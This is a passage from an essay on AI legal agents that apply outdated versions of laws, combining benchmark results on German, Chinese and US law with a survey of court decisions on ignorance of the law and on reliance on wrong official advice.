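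More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 67% to 91% when it was asked whether a named version was in force on a certain day, but left it at about 59% when the model had to name the version itself. Naming the version is unusually easy with the Civil Code because the old and new laws have different titles, whereas successive versions of section 574b all share the same number.

More reasoning did not reliably help with the Chinese cases either. On old-law cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 at every level of effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.13 and 0.15. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.02 to 0.24, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 0.02, compared with 0.29 for the version without extended reasoning.

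Hints worked better for most models. The weaker hint was only an instruction to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. The stronger one added a summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions. Qwen3-80B in reasoning mode rose from 0.03 to 0.39 with the weaker hint and 0.51 with the stronger one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.11 and 0.16, so it still failed on most old-law cases even with the summary. Hints also did little to help most models that answered without extended reasoning. Qwen3-235B went from 0.035 to 0.041 with the stronger hint, and Qwen3-30B fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

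To look for signs of what the hints changed, Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of four models' predictions at points where the written reasoning mentioned a law or its temporal effect. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over several possible next words instead of putting nearly all of it on one. Under the stronger hint, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.46 and its score from 0.02 to 0.45. This fits the idea that the model otherwise settles on the Code too early, although entropy can't show that it weighed the alternatives.

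The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, which matters to anyone who wants to put such a hint in an agent's instructions. A hint that merely pushed the model towards older law would raise the score on those cases too, and might spoil answers that had been correct under the Code.

The knowledge questions and the hints both alerted the model that there was a choice of versions, which may explain the whole pattern. An ordinary case file contains dates but no such alert, and without one the models mostly failed to check which version applied.

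### Recognizing that a precedent has been overruled

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognize an overruling in the judgment that announces it. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled an earlier decision. The models received the full text of the later case, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and had three tasks:

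- **Open question.** Name the case or cases that this decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash managed 33%, and the two other models less than 3%.
- **Confirmation.** Say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, which it always had. GPT-5 got 75% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%.
- **Reversed question.** Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 100%.

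Gemini 2.5 Pro lost most of its marks on the confirmation task by answering "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied the overruling in 55 cases. A wrong denial is a much worse error for an agent because it would lead the agent to rely on an overruled precedent.

Some answers to the open question were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two precedents, but one model named only one of them. Other answers named a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule, or one that does not appear in it. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925. The perfect scores on the reversed question show that models can apply the rule that a court cannot overrule a future decision, but they don't always apply it when they have to find the precedent themselves.

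GPT-5 was right on 82% of the decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so its figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar legal language and a shortage of old texts in the training data.

The prompt included the opinion that changed the law, so this experiment tests reading rather than the choice between an old rule and a new one. It still shows that finding the right document may not be enough. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better.

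### Do models prefer the newest version they know?

The models applied law that was too old when tested on recent German amendments, and law that was too new to Chinese disputes from before 2021. Both errors could occur if a model applies the newest version it knows, whatever the date of the facts. It would then miss amendments made after its training and apply the version it learned to facts that predate that version.

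Several findings support this. The Chinese errors were overwhelmingly in one direction. In the recitation test by Fan and colleagues, models scored highest on versions of the law from near the end of their training data and lower on both older and newer versions. The same paper describes an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 in which the old law did not let an audio-recorded will override a notarized one. The comparison agents all applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite answer, while the agent with date-filtered retrieval applied the old law.

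The results on the German historical questions fit less well with a built-in preference for recent law. From memory, ChatGPT-5.2 correctly answered half of the questions on a single section, about what guessing would give. A model that always applied current law should have got nearly all of them wrong. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for such a preference "mixed".

Models may also be applying the version of a law that their training data cover best, rather than the newest one. By the time of these tests, the Civil Code had been the subject of years of judgments, textbooks and news reports, unlike a small amendment passed just before a model's cutoff. If coverage is the explanation, models will keep applying the old rule for some time after such an amendment, even though the new one is in their training data. None of these experiments separates the two explanations. The evidence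 fits a model that applies the most recent version it has learned well and rarely checks the date of the facts.

Retraining would then help with only one of the errors. A later training cutoff brings the model closer to current law, but each change it learns well also makes its default answer wrong for past events still governed by the old version.

### Acting today and judging past conduct

An agent that acts today usually needs current law, so preferring recent rules works well until the legislature changes the law after the model's training cutoff. An agent that judges past conduct needs the law that was in force when the conduct occurred. Suppose the German tenant had emailed his objection in December 2024, and the landlord's agent reviews the file in 2026 with a model that has learned the new rule. If the agent preferred the recent rule, it would accept an objection that was invalid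 when the tenant sent it. Similarly, if the shop's agent checked last year's sales, it might report lawful sales as crimes because the product is banned now.

Many present tasks involve past events, so the two jobs overlap. Under China's transitional rules, a contract made before 2021 can fall under the old law for most purposes but under the Code for a dispute about later performance. Huang and colleagues point out that a date filter alone can't settle such cases because it can't identify which event is legally decisive.

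The latest official document can mislead even an agent that deals only with current matters. Bae (2026) notes in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that the US tax authority issues each tax year's amounts the autumn before. An agent that uses the latest document in December will apply next year's figures to this year's income.

### What exam-style tests leave out

Most legal benchmarks cannot detect when a model applies the wrong version of a law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades models on the version they apply. Checking the section numbers a model cites is not enough, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

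Even tests built around dates cover only some of the possible errors. Cymbler and colleagues list four: applying current law to past facts, applying a law that has not yet taken effect, choosing the wrong version when a question refers to the law before a particular reform, and confusing versions in a before-and-after comparison. Their French questions tested only the first. The second matters most to an agent acting today, as the Colorado labelling act showed.

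Agents can also miss transitional provisions. From 2015 South Korea used new size limits to decide which companies count as small or medium-sized, but a clause at the end of the decree, outside the main text, let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. An agent that retrieved only the main text in force in March 2017 would have the right limits but still misclassify some companies. Bae tested hand-written rules against 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies had disclosed their status. Adding this clause to the rules raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

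Bae used company records because the person who writes a test's answer key has usually read the same law as the person who built the system, and both may have misread it. One part of the Korean clause can be read in two ways. In the 189 cases where the two readings led to different results, the disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 and the other reading in 59. Companies can also misjudge their own status, so the records are evidence of practice but do not prove what the law requires.

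Exams also discourage caution. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, instructs the model not to give a disclaimer or ask the user to consult the statutes. This suits an exam, where a student has to commit to an answer, but an agent gets no credit for stopping when it is unsure which version of the law applies.

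## Court decisions on people who did not know the law

Courts dealt with outdated legal knowledge long before language models existed. A legislature could change the law while a ship was at sea, when the crew knew only the law as it stood when they left port. Cases about such crews are the closest human parallel to a knowledge cutoff, and judges disagreed about how to treat someone who had not heard of the change.

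### The general rule

Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that every sane adult is "bound to know the law, and presumed so to do". Beale's *A Selection of Cases and Other Authorities upon Criminal Law* (1894), a casebook for students, prints this passage before the 1638 case of William Levett. While looking for burglars one night, Levett thrust his rapier into a dark pantry and killed a woman whom his servant had hidden there. The judges held that this was not manslaughter, because he did not know who she was and meant her no harm. His mistake was one of fact. He would have had no defence if he had known who she was but thought that the law allowed him to kill her.

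The rule has softened very little since. *Grant v Borg* (1982) concerned a man accused of knowingly staying in Britain after his permission ran out. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Bridge wrote that it "would be revolutionary" to read "knowingly" as requiring knowledge of the law as well as of the facts. If information about the law is accessible, the court treats the defendant as knowing it.

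American law starts with the same rule. The *Model Penal Code* is a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on. Under it, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that a defendant knew, or even should have known, that his conduct was a crime, unless the definition of the offence or the Code requires it. So the shopkeeper whose agent sold a newly banned product ordinarily couldn't defend himself by proving that he had never heard of the ban.

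### News that had not reached the ship

Bailey, a sailor on the *Langley*, shot at Henry Truscott off the coast of Africa on 27 June 1799. The prosecution relied on an old act against malicious shooting and a new one, *Offences on the High Seas* (1799), which allowed courts to try further offences committed at sea. The new act had received royal assent on 10 May, forty-eight days before the shooting, and Bailey could not have known of it.

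Lord Eldon told the jury that Bailey was "in strict law, guilty" and that his ignorance could only be a reason for mercy afterwards. Beale reports that nearly all the judges of England met early in 1800 and agreed that it would be proper to apply for a pardon because the shooting came so soon after the act was passed. Later accounts say that Bailey received one. He was not an especially sympathetic defendant, since people know without a statute that shooting at others is wrong. Still, his ignorance was no defence in court, even though he had no way of hearing about the act.

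Two American judges disagreed about whether an embargo applied to people who had not yet heard of it. On 22 December 1807 Congress forbade ships in American ports from sailing abroad, but the news travelled slowly. The customs collector at St Mary's, Georgia, cleared the *Cotton Planter* for Antigua on 15 January 1808, and the ship sailed the same day. The collector received the embargo law that evening and announced it in the market the next day. The government later seized the ship, and a district court declared it forfeited.

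In *The Cotton Planter* (1810), the federal Circuit Court for New York reversed that decision. Justice Livingston accepted that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but thought the owners did not need one. For him, the case depended on when the embargo had become law at St Mary's. The act named no starting date, and he held that a trade law of this kind begins to bind in each customs district when the collector there receives it, unless the accused has already heard of it some other way. He found some support in the act's text, which let foreign ships leave with whatever cargo they had on board when they were notified. He left open whether Congress could make a law binding everywhere at once if it expressly said so.

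Justice Joseph Story took the other view two years later in *The Ann* (1812), a decision of the federal Circuit Court for Massachusetts. The crew of the brig *Ann* had heard of the embargo at Martha's Vineyard on 31 December. The ship anchored off Newburyport on 12 January and left for Jamaica the next day. The government relied on a second act, dated 9 January, which was the first to make a ship in this position liable to forfeiture. Nobody at Newburyport knew of that act when the *Ann* sailed.

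The owners could hardly claim ignorance of the embargo, but Story decided the case as though they had been wholly innocent. He held that a statute with no stated starting date binds from the day it is passed, whether or not anyone has announced it. He cited a medieval chief justice who had reasoned that everyone has notice of what Parliament does because Parliament represents the whole realm, a theory Livingston had called "too quaint to require refutation". Story wrote that he yielded to the authorities "with reluctance" and could not find one on the other side, although Livingston had decided *The Cotton Planter* the other way in 1810. That judgment was probably not yet in print, in which case Story's own knowledge of the law was incomplete.

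Story's view prevailed. In *Gozlon-Peretz v. United States* (1991), the US Supreme Court repeated that a federal statute takes effect on the day it is enacted unless Congress directs otherwise. Legislatures often set a later date. Whatever the original purpose of a delay such as Colorado's, it gives people time to learn about the new law.

A lawful voyage can also become unlawful partway through. The brig *Aurora* left Sydney in November 1871 to fish and trade among the Pacific islands. Seven months later Parliament passed the Kidnapping Act, also called the *Pacific Islanders Protection Act 1872*, to stop British subjects from committing outrages against islanders. In August 1873 a naval lieutenant named Nowell seized the *Aurora* about four miles from the island of Simbo, where its master was going to land some of the islanders who had worked for him. According to *Island Labour Trade*,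 a *Samoa Times* report of June 1880 in the Papers Past archive, nobody on board had heard of the act.

The shipowner sued the lieutenant over the seizure, and in *Burns v Nowell* (1880) the English Court of Appeal held that the *Aurora* had not been committing an offence and that, in the circumstances, the master had taken the only proper course by carrying the men home. Lawyers cite the case for the principle that when a statute outlaws an activity already under way, people must have a reasonable time to stop, and that their ignorance of the statute is relevant to how long is reasonable. The owner still lost his claim, because the lieutenant had honestly and reasonably, though mistakenly, believed that he was enforcing the act. All three judges thought this very hard on the owner, who had done nothing unlawful.

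A county court in British Columbia was similarly lenient in 1944, when it acquitted four hunters of game offences. The law had changed while they were in the wilderness.

### Laws that nobody could look up

News of an embargo eventually reaches every port, but some legal commands are never made public, and courts have been more generous to people who did not know about those. In early 1959, Lim Chin Aik lived in Malaya and visited his family in Singapore every day. On 28 May, a Singapore minister issued an order barring him from entering. An immigration official received the order, but the prosecution had no evidence that anyone had published it or told Lim. He moved in with his family, and the police arrested him on 29 June. A magistrate held that the order took effect "whether the accused knew of its existence or not", and fined him $1,250.

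In *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1962), the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from Singapore, quashed a conviction for breaching a government order. The prosecution had argued that the order was part of the law and that ignorance of it was no excuse. The judges replied that this rule cannot apply where the state has made no provision for publishing an order or for enabling the person affected to learn of it through appropriate inquiry.

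They also rejected the argument that the offence was one of strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Their reasoning bears on anyone who uses software to run a business. Strict liability makes sense, they wrote, only if the defendant can do something to promote obedience to the law, such as supervising or inspecting, improving his business methods, or influencing the people under him. A butcher, for example, can do this by checking his meat. Lim had nothing similar to check, and nobody suggested that he could have kept asking the authorities whether they had made an order against him.

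The *Model Penal Code* contains a similar exception in section 2.04(3)(a). A person who believes their conduct is not an offence has a defence if they did not know of the enactment defining the offence and the state had not published it or otherwise made it reasonably available before the conduct. Both conditions must be met, and the defendant must prove that the defence is more likely true than not. The next paragraph of the Code provides a separate defence for reliance on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong.

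The exception is narrow because legislatures nearly always publish their statutes somewhere. But publication may help little in practice. Prior, Hof and colleagues found that an amendment was missing from the German government's website, though it had appeared in the official gazette. Germany does not use the Model Penal Code, but under the Code's wording, a person who had consulted only that website could hardly argue that the amendment was unpublished.

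### A constitutional limit in *Lambert v. California*

The US Constitution adds a little protection for people who did not know the law, even when it has been published. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the authorities. Virginia Lambert, who had been convicted of forgery, did not know about this requirement. The police arrested her on suspicion of another offence, and a court fined her $250 for failing to register and put her on probation for three years. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed her conviction by five votes to four.

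The majority relied on a combination of facts. Lambert had only remained in Los Angeles, and nothing about living there would have prompted her to ask whether she had to register. The prosecution had not shown that she knew or probably knew of the duty, and when she did learn of it, she had no chance to comply and avoid the penalty. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018) points out that this rule reaches further than the Model Penal Code's exception. That exception would not have helped Lambert, because anyone could have read the Los Angeles ordinance.

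Justice Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law", and he was largely right. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to people who possessed unregistered hand grenades, since anyone with a grenade should expect grenades to be regulated. Lower courts have also read the decision narrowly. In *United States v. Wilson* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had kept guns while under a restraining order. Congress had made this a crime only in 1994, and the judge who issued the order had not mentioned guns. Judge Richard Posner dissented, arguing that Wilson had no reason to suspect that such a law existed.

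The shopkeeper would have a weaker defense than Wilson. Selling goods is an act, unlike merely staying in a city, and every shopkeeper knows that the law regulates what may be sold. *Lambert* might be more useful to someone who uses an agent for household paperwork and misses a new duty to register that arises only from where he lives. Even then, his argument would depend on what he knew and had reason to ask, and it would be just as strong without the agent.

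### Offences that require knowledge of the law

A mistake of law can also defeat a charge indirectly. Many offences require a particular state of mind, which a defendant with a false belief about the law may not have had. Section 2.04(1) of the *Model Penal Code* recognizes this and treats mistakes of law and fact alike here. *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, a chapter of the same textbook, calls this a failure of proof, because the prosecution has not established everything the offence requires. The chapter adds that the mistake is almost always about some law other than the one the defendant is accused of breaking.

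In 1828, an English court tried a man named Hall for robbery. He had set wire snares on Lord Ducie's land, and a gamekeeper confiscated them along with a pheasant that one of them had caught. Hall threatened to beat the gamekeeper's brains out with a large stick and got everything back. He was wrong to think that he owned the pheasant, and the prosecution argued that the law gave him no right to the snares either. The judge nevertheless told the jury to consider whether Hall honestly believed that they were his, because robbery requires an intention to steal, and a man who thinks he is recovering his own property doesn't have it. This defence was available because Hall's mistake was about the law of property; a belief that robbery was legal would not have excused him.

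England (2024), in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law*, observes that as criminal law has grown more complex, offences increasingly raise the question of whether a defendant must also be at fault about a legal matter. The old maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse then appears to conflict with the equally old requirement of a guilty mind.

The conflict is sharpest in American tax law, where Congress has made many offences depend on acting "willfully". John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after 1979. He had attended meetings of a group opposed to income tax and said he sincerely believed wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that an honest belief was no defence unless it was also reasonable. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected this instruction. The court has long interpreted "willfully" in these statutes to mean intentionally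 violating a legal duty the defendant knows about, because tax law is so complicated. Someone who honestly misunderstands the duty therefore does not violate it willfully, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable.

The decision did not keep a second jury from convicting Cheek. The court held that his other belief, that the income tax was unconstitutional, was irrelevant, because someone who has studied the tax code closely enough to reject it evidently knows what it requires. It also noted that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more likely a jury is to think the defendant didn't really hold it.

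*Cheek* may be the most useful of these cases for someone who uses an agent. If an agent prepares a tax return with a deduction that Congress has repealed, and the user signs it in good faith, he would still owe the tax, with interest and possibly a civil penalty. But it would be hard to convict him of willfully evading it. Conviction would be easier if he had suspected that the deduction was gone and told the agent not to check, because a jury could infer that he knew.

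Most criminal statutes don't work like this. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who acts knowingly also acts willfully, unless the legislature evidently intended to require more, and *Grant v Borg* shows how little "knowingly" usually requires. The shopkeeper's liability would therefore depend heavily on how the ban was worded. If it punished anyone who "knowingly sells" the product, his knowledge that the shop was selling it would probably be enough.

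### Civil claims

Civil law gives even less weight to what a defendant believed about the law. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm had begun a foreclosure case against Karen Jerman on behalf of a lender. The firm notified her that it would assume the debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. The debt had been paid, and the firm withdrew its case when the lender confirmed this. Jerman then sued because the federal debt collection statute did not say that such a dispute had to be in writing. Like the landlord's agent, the firm had insisted on a formality that the law did not require.

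Courts had disagreed about the requirement, so the firm's reading was hardly careless. The statute protects a debt collector who violates it through an unintentional "bona fide error" despite having reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. But the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this defence does not cover a mistake about what the statute means. It quoted an 1833 opinion by Story that applied the maxim to civil as well as criminal cases. In the majority's view, reasonable procedures are the kind that prevent clerical and factual errors. A firm's good faith could still affect the amount of damages.

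*Jerman* suggests that a deployer could not excuse its agent's legal error by showing that it had tested the agent and set it up to search for current law, unless the statute clearly provided for such a defence. However, the court was interpreting a single statute, and the dissenting judges thought that the same words did cover a reasonable legal mistake. The quality of the deployer's procedures would be central to a negligence claim, because the claimant has to prove a lack of care.

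A person who pays money because of a mistake of law can sometimes recover it. English courts used to refuse such claims. In *Bilbie against Lumley and Others* (1802), the court held that a person who paid with full knowledge of the facts could not reclaim the money on the ground that he was ignorant of the law. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council* (1998). If an agent in England paid a charge that its principal no longer owed, the principal might therefore get the money back. The claim depends on the mistake and doesn't require any wrongdoing by the recipient.

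### Which agents resemble the sailor

The model behind the landlord's agent had missed a change in the law that was seven weeks old, which put it in almost exactly Bailey's position. But Bailey was off the coast of Africa, while the new version of section 574b was online the whole time. Livingston and the Privy Council cared whether the accused had any means of learning about the law. An agent with a search tool has such means even when the law changed after its model's knowledge cutoff, so it is closer to a captain in harbour who sails without asking for news.

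An agent without a connection is more like the sailor Bailey, but the person facing the court is usually its principal, who was not cut off from news of the law. The ship cases already distinguished between owners and crew. In *The Cotton Planter*, Livingston was satisfied that the owners had not known of the embargo, and did not treat the crew's isolation as enough. A shopkeeper who runs an offline model on his own computer can still read the news. If he turned off the agent's search tool to save money, he also caused the isolation himself, which Bailey did not.

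The resemblance is close when the user is also cut off from the outside world, such as someone on a vessel or at a remote camp who relies on a model stored on a laptop. If a new law made an ordinary activity criminal during that time, he would be in much the same position as the hunters in British Columbia. Any defence would be based on his own isolation, and relying on the model would not strengthen it. Under Story's rule, even isolation might get him only a lighter sentence or a pardon.

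*Lim Chin Aik* covers another group of cases, in which the authorities never published the order, so an agent could not find it however often it searched. The Privy Council doubted that a man could keep asking whether the law had changed, but an agent can check a public register every hour with little effort. Where such a register exists, courts may come to expect more checking from people who have agents than they expected from Lim, and be less willing to excuse their ignorance. This is a prediction that none of these cases settles.

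*Burns v Nowell* is the best parallel for long tasks. A shop's agent may be partway through a month-long sales campaign when a ban takes effect. If the principle about a reasonable time to stop applies, that time would probably be short, because the shop can halt its agent within minutes of learning about the ban, whereas the *Aurora* had to sail to Simbo.

None of these parallels fits an agent that searches for the law and finds an outdated text. Its principal cannot claim that he had no way to learn the law, but he can say that he tried to follow it and that someone supplied the wrong version. Whether that excuses him depends largely on who supplied it.

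## Court decisions on people who relied on a wrong statement of the law

A Maryland minister named Hopkins put up a sign advertising that he performed weddings, although state law forbade such signs. He said the local prosecutor had told him the sign was legal. Maryland's highest court upheld his conviction in *Hopkins v. State* (1949), holding that bad advice from a lawyer or a public official does not excuse a crime.

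Some American courts had already found this rule too harsh. *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision* (Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1911 Missouri case of a man named White, who left prison with pardon papers. He showed them to election officials, who wrongly told him he could vote. A court convicted him of voting illegally. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed the conviction, remarking that even trained judges often have great difficulty saying what the law is.

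American law now largely follows the Missouri court when an official gave the advice, but most courts still apply the Maryland rule when it came from a private lawyer. A company's AI agent isn't an official either, so a user who relied on its advice starts with a weaker defense.

### What the official-reliance defence requires

Section 2.04(3)(b) of the *Model Penal Code* contains the official-reliance defence, which excuses someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that proved wrong. The defendant must have believed that his conduct was not an offence, and the statement he relied on must appear in one of four kinds of source:

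- a statute or other enactment
- a judicial decision, opinion or judgment
- an administrative order or grant of permission
- an official interpretation by the public officer or body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law that defines the offence.

The textbook chapter *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense* gives three reasons for the defence. The threat of punishment can hardly deter someone whose conduct the proper authority has approved. That person has also done what the state wants, which is to obey the law as the authority explained it. Finally, it is unfair for the state to authorize an act and then prosecute it. Only the unfairness argument strictly needs an official source, since a person who follows a careful lawyer's advice is trying just as hard to obey.

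The official must also have authority to interpret the law in question. In the chapter's example, a woman with a felony conviction is charged with illegally possessing a muzzle-loading hunting rifle. She may rely on her probation officer's assurance that she could have it, but not on the same assurance from a state game official, who has no authority to interpret the criminal law. Similarly, a motorist can't rely on an emergency telephone operator who tells her to ignore a police officer's order to pull over. The setting also matters, so a formal opinion letter from a state's attorney general is usually enough, but an off-the-cuff remark usually isn't.

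The reliance must be reasonable. The Code defines a reasonable belief as one that a person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding, and carelessness counts as negligence only if it departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take. If the same standard applies to reliance, a defendant could make a small lapse and still have the defence. He bears the burden of proof, as he does under the Code's exception for unpublished laws.

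The defence also requires that a court or other authority found the statement "invalid or erroneous" after the defendant relied on it. This condition matters for outdated law because a repealed statute is usually neither. Suppose the shopkeeper checked the statute book a month before the ban and acted on what he read there. The text was correct when he read it, and the legislature then replaced it. Nobody has since found a mistake in it, so the defence doesn't apply. It can apply if an official goes on stating the old rule after the law has changed.

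### Three cases of wrong official advice

The US Supreme Court based a similar defence on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Raley v. State of Ohio* (1959), Ohio's Un-American Activities Commission had questioned four people about suspected subversion. The chairman told one of them, Anna Morgan, that she could refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate her, and she and the others refused. But an Ohio statute gave such witnesses immunity from state prosecution over their testimony, which took away their right to refuse. The commission's members were all state legislators, but they had apparently overlooked the statute.

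The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the convictions because everyone is presumed to know Ohio law. The US Supreme Court called convicting the witnesses "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State" and reversed all but one of the convictions, on which the justices split evenly. The chairman had never explicitly told one of the witnesses, Emmett Brown, that he could refuse to answer, but the Court found it enough that the chairman's questions and remarks made sense only if Brown had that right.

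*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) concerned a protest by about 2,000 people against the arrest of 23 students who had picketed segregated lunch counters. Louisiana made it a crime to picket "near" a courthouse intending to influence the court. The police chief told the protest's leader, B. Elton Cox, to keep his group on the far side of the street, 101 feet from the courthouse steps. Cox complied, but a court later gave him the maximum sentence of a year in jail and a $5,000 fine for demonstrating there.

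The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that the word "near" in the statute is so imprecise that officers on the spot must have some room to interpret it, and that the state should want demonstrators to rely on those officers. The court added that giving officers this latitude was "a far cry" from letting the police permit murder or robbery.

The case closest to an outdated-law error involved a chemical manufacturer. An 1899 act prohibited the discharge of "refuse" into navigable waters. For decades the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the act, had read it as covering only refuse that got in the way of ships. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that "refuse" included all pollutants, but when the Corps revised its regulations in December 1968, it kept the old reading. In August 1970 the company discharged waste into the Monongahela River four times, and the government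 prosecuted it. The trial court refused to hear evidence that the company had relied on the regulations, and fined it $2,500 on each count.

In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the trial court should have heard evidence that the company had relied on the responsible agency's regulations. The Court said the company had a right to look to the agency for guidance, even though the guidance was wrong and a published 1966 decision had contradicted it for four years. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the company had actually relied on the regulations and whether that was reasonable. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist would have upheld the conviction because they thought the 1966 decision had made the law "absolutely clear".

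Chin and colleagues infer from *Raley* and the chemical company's case that private citizens do not have to know more about the law than officials do. That seems right, although a company with lawyers may find it harder to show that its reliance was reasonable.

Chin and colleagues also argue that the constitutional defence is always at least as good for the defendant as the Model Penal Code's. Most courts require that a government official told the defendant the conduct was legal and that the defendant actually relied on this, reasonably and in good faith. Some states have narrowed their statutory versions further. The provision in the *2019 Texas Statutes* (2019), for example, covers only written statements, so it would not have helped Morgan, who received spoken advice. Other states exclude strict-liability offences. According to Chin and colleagues, defendants sometimes plead only the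 statute and lose a case they might have won under the Constitution.

The difference could matter to someone who relies on an official website that still shows a repealed text, as the German government's site did. An American prosecutor could argue that such a page is only a copy of an old enactment and not one of the four sources listed in the Model Penal Code. The constitutional defence has no such list, and the defendant could argue that the government misled him about the law. How an American court would decide this is uncertain.

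### The defendant's own reading

Julio Marrero was a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut. In 1977 the police arrested him in a Manhattan social club for carrying a loaded pistol without a permit. New York exempted "peace officers" from the permit requirement, and its definition included guards of "any state prison or of any penal correctional institution". Marrero thought this covered him. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, but an appeal court reinstated it by three votes to two, so three of the six judges who had considered the question read the law as he had.

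In *People v. Marrero* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals upheld Marrero's conviction by four votes to three. He argued that he had relied on an official statement of the law, the statute itself. The majority replied that the defence covers people who rely on a statute that permitted their conduct until a court struck it down, and that this statute had never permitted what Marrero did. He also cited the views of fellow officers and teachers, but they had no official authority to interpret the statute.

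New York's legislature had left out the Model Penal Code's requirement that the statement of law be "afterward determined to be invalid or erroneous". The majority read that requirement into the statute because otherwise "the exception would swallow the rule". It feared that defendants would invent misreadings to put before a jury. In dissent, Judge Hancock asked why society should punish a law-abiding man who had acted on a reasonable reading of a statute. He thought the punishment would serve neither retribution nor deterrence.

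The dissent has the better argument about blame, since half the judges had read the statute the same way Marrero did. But the majority's rule is easier to apply, and the textbook chapter presents it as the general rule. It also leaves an agent's user little room to claim the excuse. If an agent reads the current statute and misunderstands it, the user is relying on a private misreading, much like Marrero's.

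### Law that a court later overturns

The official-reliance defence is strongest when a person followed the law and a court changed it afterwards. The Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/4-8* protects someone who relies on a statute that a court later holds invalid, or on a decision of the state's higher courts or a federal appeals court that is later overruled or reversed. The commentary on Hawaii's code, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, explains that although courts must sometimes overrule official statements of the law, discouraging people from relying on them "while they stand" would serve no purpose.

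That last condition excludes most outdated-law errors. Reliance on a precedent is an excuse only if it occurred before a court overruled the precedent. The Arkansas statute *Ignorance or mistake* makes this explicit by accepting reliance on the "latest" decision of the highest state or federal court. An agent that doesn't recognize an overruling, as GPT-5 often didn't in the Supreme Court experiment, would lead its user to an earlier decision that no longer supports the excuse.

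The Supreme Court seems to have been more generous in three cases about the police. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), a detective searched a car-wrecking yard without a warrant because a state statute allowed it, and a federal court held the statute unconstitutional the next day. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), officers searched a car in a way that binding precedent permitted, and the Supreme Court changed the rule while Davis's appeal was pending. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), a sergeant stopped a car because one of its brake lights was broken, and a state court later decided that the law required only one working light. Each time, the Supreme Court let the prosecution use what the police had found.

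These cases were about whether courts could use evidence obtained by police officers who had the law wrong but were not themselves being prosecuted. American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and in *Krull* and *Davis* there was no misconduct to deter because the officers had followed the law as it stood. *Heien* went further and held that the stop itself was lawful, since the Constitution forbids only unreasonable searches and seizures and a reasonable officer can misread an unclear statute. Chief Justice Roberts explained that a driver could not use the same excuse to avoid a penalty. If the law had required two working lights, Heien could not have escaped a ticket by saying he reasonably thought that one was enough.

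The shopkeeper therefore gains nothing from them. They could matter if a police force used an AI agent to look up traffic law. Under *Heien*, however, officers gain no benefit from sloppy study of the law, and failing to check for an amendment might well count as sloppy.

### Advice from a private lawyer

Most American courts refuse to excuse a defendant who followed a lawyer's wrong advice. One reason is that a client could shop around for a lawyer willing to approve anything. Another is that courts would find it hard to decide whether advice from any lawyer is enough, or only advice from an experienced one or a specialist. A third reason, found throughout *Marrero*, is that the state did not cause the mistake, so it does nothing unfair by prosecuting.

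*When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense* finds the first two reasons weak. Lawyers who sell dishonest opinions risk professional discipline or prosecution, and a jury could decide whether the client had made reasonable efforts to get good advice. A rule that encouraged people to consult lawyers would probably also increase knowledge of the law, which is the purpose of the strict rule.

Delaware's Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Long v. State* (1949), the same year that Maryland's court rejected Hopkins's defence. Long had asked a local lawyer whether an Arkansas divorce would be valid, and the lawyer said it would. Long got the divorce, returned to Delaware and remarried. Delaware then prosecuted him for bigamy because he had not lived in Arkansas as its divorce law required. The court held that the jury should have heard about the lawyer's advice, because it found it hard to see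 what more anyone could expect of a model citizen.

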